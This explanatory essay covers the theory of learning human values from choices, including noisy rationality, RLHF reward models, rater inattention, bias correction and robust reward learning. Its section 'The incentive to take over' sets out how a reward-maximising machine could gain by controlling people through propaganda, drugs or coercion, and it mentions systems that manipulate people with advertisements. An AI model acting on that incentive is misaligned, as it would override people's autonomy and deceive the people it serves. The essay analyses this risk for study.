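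The remaining disagreement is about whether separating a person's values from their biases takes more information than describing their behaviour. A sensible decomposition generates both the behaviour and a detailed record of the person's errors, so it must be longer than the shortest program for the behaviour alone, unless some simple procedure can extract the errors from the behaviour. Defenders of this argument take the lack of any known procedure as evidence that there isn't one. Critics answer that this assumes what it sets out to prove, because if the brain does generate behaviour from values and biases, including the record of errors makes the program no longer.

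The critics are right that Conjecture 9 remains unproven, and its truth may depend on how brains are organised. But their hypothesis is demanding, because it requires the most compact description of a brain's behaviour to divide into the same values and mistakes that people would recognise on reflection. If the description has many interacting parts instead, someone still has to decide which parts to respect as values and which to correct as mistakes.

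### What an added premise buys

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumption* for a premise about what counts as a value or a mistake. Such a premise would settle whether a behaviour reflects one or the other, but observation can't supply it. Examples in *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) include "people are at least weakly rational" and the judgement that anchoring is a bias in a particular case, such as the one with the social security numbers.

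Asking people what they want does not remove the need for assumptions. When a smoker says they want to quit, that statement is also behaviour. An observer who believes the smoker is always rational can interpret it as an attempt to please the listener, much as voters discount a politician's promises. To take it as sincere, the observer must assume something about when people mean what they say.

Armstrong does not rule out knowledge of people's preferences. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for a machine to make sense of psychology papers and novels, from which it learns the rest. In his pessimistic scenario, the categories are too entangled for this, and the machine would go wrong whenever it moved beyond its examples. For instance, moral ideas of purity draw on the emotion of disgust, and anchoring is formally very similar to a taste.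 He leaves open the empirical question of which scenario is closer to the truth.

Another approach is to examine what happens inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only the two remaining tens would beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both explain the call.

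Alice's algorithm could show what she wants. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants to win Bob over. But this works only if the part labelled "card estimate" actually estimates cards, and brains do not come with labels. Watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's hand would convince most people of her motive, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this reasoning already relies on many normative assumptions.

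*Learning human preferences*, the post with the hockey comment, argues that simplicity works well for finding an algorithm that could produce the observed behaviour, but poorly for deciding which parts of that algorithm are beliefs and which are preferences. The simplest labelling has beliefs and preferences only pass information along and assigns everything else to an "action selector", which is the indifferent planner again. Additional assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, can rule out such labellings.

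In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out exactly what follows from two premises. They consider someone who is still learning what is good for them, such as a viewer trying out different kinds of film. An observer sees which films the viewer chooses but not how much the viewer enjoys each one.

The first premise is that the person is a *no-regret learner*, whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then identify the best action reasonably well by guessing that it is the person's latest action. But the observer can't learn how much better that action is than the others, or whether it is better at all. If the person always picks the same action, it may be the only one worth anything, or all the actions may be equally good.

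This premise rules out the anti-greedy and tempted planners for the guest who always picks cake, because both would keep losing value forever. The greedy and indifferent planners remain, so the host can safely serve cake. The answer is clear, but it depends on assuming that nobody gives in to the same temptation indefinitely, and the smoker is a counterexample.

The second premise is noisy rationality, combined with estimates of value that become accurate over time. This allows the observer to recover the whole reward function, because people now make worse mistakes less often. If a guest eventually chooses cake 88% of the time and salad 12%, and β = 1, then cake is worth about 2 more than salad, since ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. With β = 2, the same choices imply a difference of only about 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues must therefore assume that the observer knows β. They fix the sum of the rewards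 because adding the same amount to every option doesn't change the choices. They acknowledge that noisy rationality isn't a model of bounded rationality.

Baker's principle that people plan roughly rationally is a premise of the same kind. It excludes the anti-greedy planner by making better actions more likely, and the tempted planner by treating all mistakes as random. Baker and colleagues propose it as a description of how observers think, and the impossibility proof supports it in that role. People often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation, and an expectation of rough rationality is a natural candidate.

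## What do these limits mean for AI systems that learn from human choices?

A system can predict people's choices accurately and still be wrong about what they want. Owain Evans and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made this argument in *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017). *Misspecification* means fitting data with a model that does not describe how the data arose, such as when an observer treats a habit as a series of random slips.

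Suppose someone spends 99 days on dull work to reach an important goal on the 100th. An observer who thinks the person enjoys dull work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who understands the goal could get all 100 right, but scores only 98 if they misjudge when the person will rest and get two days wrong. Training that rewards accurate prediction would then select the first observer's model, which is wrong about the person's values.

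The error starts to matter when a system acts in a new situation. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the first model predicts that the person will ignore it, and an assistant built on that model would keep finding them dull work. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a model that correctly understands the goal should also predict the finer details of behaviour, and so eventually predict better than its rivals. They reply that in linguistics, models that treated a sentence as a plain string of words predicted the next word better than models that represented its grammar, although linguists had expected the opposite.

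### Noisy rationality in training from comparisons

A common way to train language models on human choices is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a program that scores any response, so that differences in score predict which response people pick. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

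The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(first preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Under Baker's softmax model of noisy rationality, people choosing between two responses with scores r₁ and r₂ pick the first with probability exp(βr₁)/(exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(βr₁) gives 1/(1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))), which is the Bradley–Terry model when β = 1. With β = 1, people choose a response that scores 1 point higher 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher 95% of the time.

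The raters are not planning a route, but the formula still treats their mistakes as random. An even split of votes can therefore only mean that the two responses are equally good. Direct preference optimization, which does not use a separate reward model, relies on the same formula.

### Differences that raters miss

Raters can also split evenly between two responses because they didn't notice the difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Two answers to a medical question may read equally well although one recommends a dangerous dose. If raters have a minute each and no reference book, they may split evenly, and the reward model will learn to score the answers equally.

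Xing's model of a vote is:

log odds of choosing the first response = η + β × (true difference in value)

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes for the first response to votes for the second. The true difference is the one raters would see if they took everything relevant into account. The default η represents influences unrelated to value, such as a habit of picking the longer response. β measures attention and can vary between comparisons. The idea comes from *rational inattention*, an economic theory of bounded rationality in which people pay attention only as far as it is worth the effort. Xing derives the formula from that theory in one special case and assumes it in the others.

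A true difference of 0.2 with β = 1 produces a 55% majority, and so does a true difference of 4 with β = 0.05. Collecting more votes makes the 55% estimate more precise but doesn't help distinguish the two cases. When attention is low, it also takes more votes to learn even which response is better. When the vote is close, halving β roughly quadruples the minimum number of votes needed.

Unequal attention can even put responses in the wrong order. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. The example has one adjustable number, which is 0.4 in this table:

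| Pair | True difference | Attention (β) | Votes for the better response | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair receives the same number of votes, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. A language model trained on these scores would learn to prefer B to A, even though the majority correctly preferred A.

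This happens because A's lead over C in the scores must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. In log odds, the votes put A ahead of B by 0.4 and B ahead of C by 2.0, so A should lead C by 2.4, but it leads by only 0.4. No set of scores fits all three results, and the best-fitting scores raise B because of its large win over C. Xing proves that scores can reproduce the votes exactly only if the log odds add up in this way around every loop of comparisons. Equal attention to every pair would guarantee this and give the right ranking. The example also requires raters to attend least to the pair that differs most, which could happen if A and C look alike on the surface.

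A better fitting method would not solve the problem, because Xing also proves that comparisons alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults. The proof takes any values for the responses and any levels of attention, then sets the default for each pair to whatever is left over:

η = observed log odds − β × (assumed difference in value)

The model then reproduces the votes exactly for any set of values, because the values have no effect when β = 0. The indifferent planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof works the same way. If the observer can rule out defaults, each majority shows which response is better, but not by how much. With suitable levels of attention, the votes in the table fit values of 100, 1 and 0 as well as they fit 2, 1 and 0.

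Xing tested whether one score per model could explain real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from different language models. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs from 57,477 comparisons, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained. In simulated votes that followed the Bradley–Terry model, the unexplained share averaged 2.5% by chance alone, and a share as high as 4.2% was rare (p = 0.008).

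One score per model comes close to explaining the votes, but doesn't fully explain them. After a rough correction for noise, the misfit is about 0.0013 bits per vote, and the evidence for any misfit weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The result also doesn't show that attention causes the misfit. The data pool many people and prompts, and one score per model could fail to fit the votes because programmers and poets want different things from a chatbot.

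Even a perfect fit between the scores and the raters' votes would not show that the scores are right. If raters consistently favour a confident tone, the scores can fit their votes exactly, but a confident tone will raise an answer's score even when it doesn't make the answer better.

Xing suggests recording more than the votes. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. However, the experiment varied the size of the difference but not how well hidden it was, so it doesn't show whether response times can be used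 to distinguish a hidden difference from a small one.

### The incentive to take over

Even a system that has correctly inferred someone's values may have a reason to act against their will, as Armstrong and Mindermann explain in an appendix to their proof. Suppose the host in the cake example is a machine, and the tempted guest values salad at 1 and cake at 0.4 but always picks cake. The machine can leave the guest alone, or it can override the guest's choices and make them pursue, with perfect rationality, any aim it selects. Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind methods such as propaganda, drugs and coercive brain surgery.

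If the machine leaves the guest alone, the guest eats cake and receives 0.4. If it turns the guest into a perfect maximiser of the guest's own values, the guest eats salad and receives 1. A machine that maximises the guest's inferred reward will therefore take over. Its gain of 0.6 equals the guest's regret, so the more irrational people are in a machine's model, the more gain it predicts from controlling them. Models that account for temptation don't remove this incentive and can even strengthen it, since a machine that modelled the guest as a perfectly rational cake lover would predict no gain from taking over.

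A perfectly rational person may not be safe either. The machine might assign a small probability to people truly wanting whatever it makes them pursue. It could then give the person an aim that is very easy to satisfy and hardly interferes with their original values. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, because a large enough reward can outweigh its improbability.

The argument about the imperfectly rational guest holds only if the machine cares about nothing except the inferred reward, can control people reliably and without penalty, and has no gentler option in the model, such as offering advice. The inferred reward function must also place no value on people making their own choices. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

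The last assumption is the easiest to challenge. If the guest values choosing freely at more than 0.6, the machine gains nothing by taking over. But the machine's builders would have to know how much people value choosing freely, and they can't learn that from behaviour alone.

A milder version requires much less power over people. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that systems may already show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the resulting purchases that people like the products.

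### Correcting for biases

One possible remedy is to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming noisy rationality. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this by training a *differentiable planner* to imitate the way a person plans. Such a planner approximates planning with calculations that training can adjust step by step. Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the reward function than assuming the wrong bias. But a differentiable planner is less accurate than an exact one, and this inaccuracy hurt the estimates far more than learning the bias improved them. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning with existing knowledge of human biases.

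Even an accurate learned planner would need a normative assumption about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. This method assumes that the true planner is close to noisily rational.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the Bradley–Terry model but give every vote its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The vote's β is then:

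β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets how much suspicion it takes to discount a vote, and k sets how sharply β falls around that threshold. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a vote with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, while a vote with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

They tested the method on questions designed to trigger biases. In a well-known example of such a question, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Horter and colleagues simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, and trained a language model on their votes. The figures show how often each model gave the unbiased answer on the larger of their two datasets:

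| Model | Unbiased answers |
|---|---|
| Before training on the votes | 42.4% |
| Trained with the same β for every vote | about 1.7% |
| Trained with a separate β for each vote | 67.6% |

No fixed β works, because changing its value changes the size of the fitted difference between two answers but not which answer scores higher. With three votes against one, the unbiased answer can score higher only if its vote has more than three times the β of each opposing vote, so the judge in effect has to overrule the majority. Consistent with this, the method improved on a fixed β by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most 1 point for the four types on which the judge was close to guessing.

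So the method works when the judge can already identify which answer is biased. Horter and colleagues also used a few labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was consistently wrong. Probability theory gives the Linda problem a correct answer, but no such theory settles whether a smoker's next cigarette is a mistake. Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but say they do so only where psychologists have repeatedly found people to be less rational. That defence is convincing for errors of probability, but less so where people still disagree about the rational choice, as they do about some gambles. The votes were also simulated, so the method has not yet been tested on human raters whose true preferences are unknown.

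### Allowing for several possible values

A system could also account for uncertainty about which reward function is right. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) collect every reward function compatible with the evidence and choose the action whose worst result across them is least bad. Most existing methods pick one compatible reward function more or less arbitrarily and treat it as the true one.

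In one illustration, a simulated person called Alice places different values on the balls, squares and triangles along a road. The system has to estimate how strongly she prefers a policy of steering right to one of steering left. Six pieces of evidence leave a range of possible answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The system answers with the midpoint, 0.20, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. The true figure is 0.39. A system that arbitrarily picked a reward function compatible with the evidence could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The range includes zero, so the evidence doesn't show which way Alice prefers to steer, and the method makes this uncertainty visible.

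The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is among the compatible ones. Lazzati and Metelli can relax the assumption of rationality by requiring only that a person's behaviour fall short of the best possible by at most t. This allows for systematic mistakes as well as random ones, which is an advance on noisy rationality, but someone has to choose t. If t is too small, the method rules out the smoker's true values. If t is as large as possible, the behaviour rules out no reward function, and the system, like the host, can do no better than toss a coin. Their algorithm also covers only one kind of task, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another.

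More evidence can narrow the range, but it can't correct a false assumption about how the evidence arose. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that chooses the environments in which to watch an expert, and it needs up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested. In an appendix, they consider an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal, or whose choices are more or less random than the learner assumes. They prove a limit on how much value a system loses by acting on the reward function it learns. Leaving aside constant factors, the limit has two parts:

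loss ≤ error from limited data + the expert's own loss

The first part shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, while the second stays the same. Villin and colleagues write that "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias".

Their result applies to small errors. It assumes the expert is noisily rational for some reward function close to the true one, and that the same function explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. People who give in to temptation, like the Naive gym member, may not fit these assumptions.

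### Narrow and familiar tasks

The same theorem offers some support for assuming approximate rationality. When the learner's only mistake is to assume the wrong β, the limit on the expert's own loss grows with the square of the relative error, so a 10% error adds only 1/25 as much to the limit as a 50% error. An experiment by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues also supports this simple assumption, because their more flexible model introduced larger errors than it removed.

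Critics of the assumption accept that it often works. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to treat people as fully informed when they choose their favourite photos from a display. Armstrong and Mindermann say that inferring preferences from supposedly rational behaviour is "an often acceptable approximation" in economics, and that current methods can perform well on many well-specified problems.

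Choosing photos is a favourable case because people can see everything that matters and don't have to resist temptation or plan ahead. A system that then sorts more photos is also doing the task it learned from, for the same person, who can easily move any misplaced photo. Under these conditions, a more elaborate model of human error would probably add little.

A rater comparing two long computer programs may prefer the tidier one even though it has a security flaw that would take hours to find. Further votes from equally hurried raters would repeat the mistake. A language model trained on those votes may then write code with similar flaws for people who have no reason to suspect them. Asking the raters to choose more consistently wouldn't help, but giving them more time or a tool that finds such flaws could.
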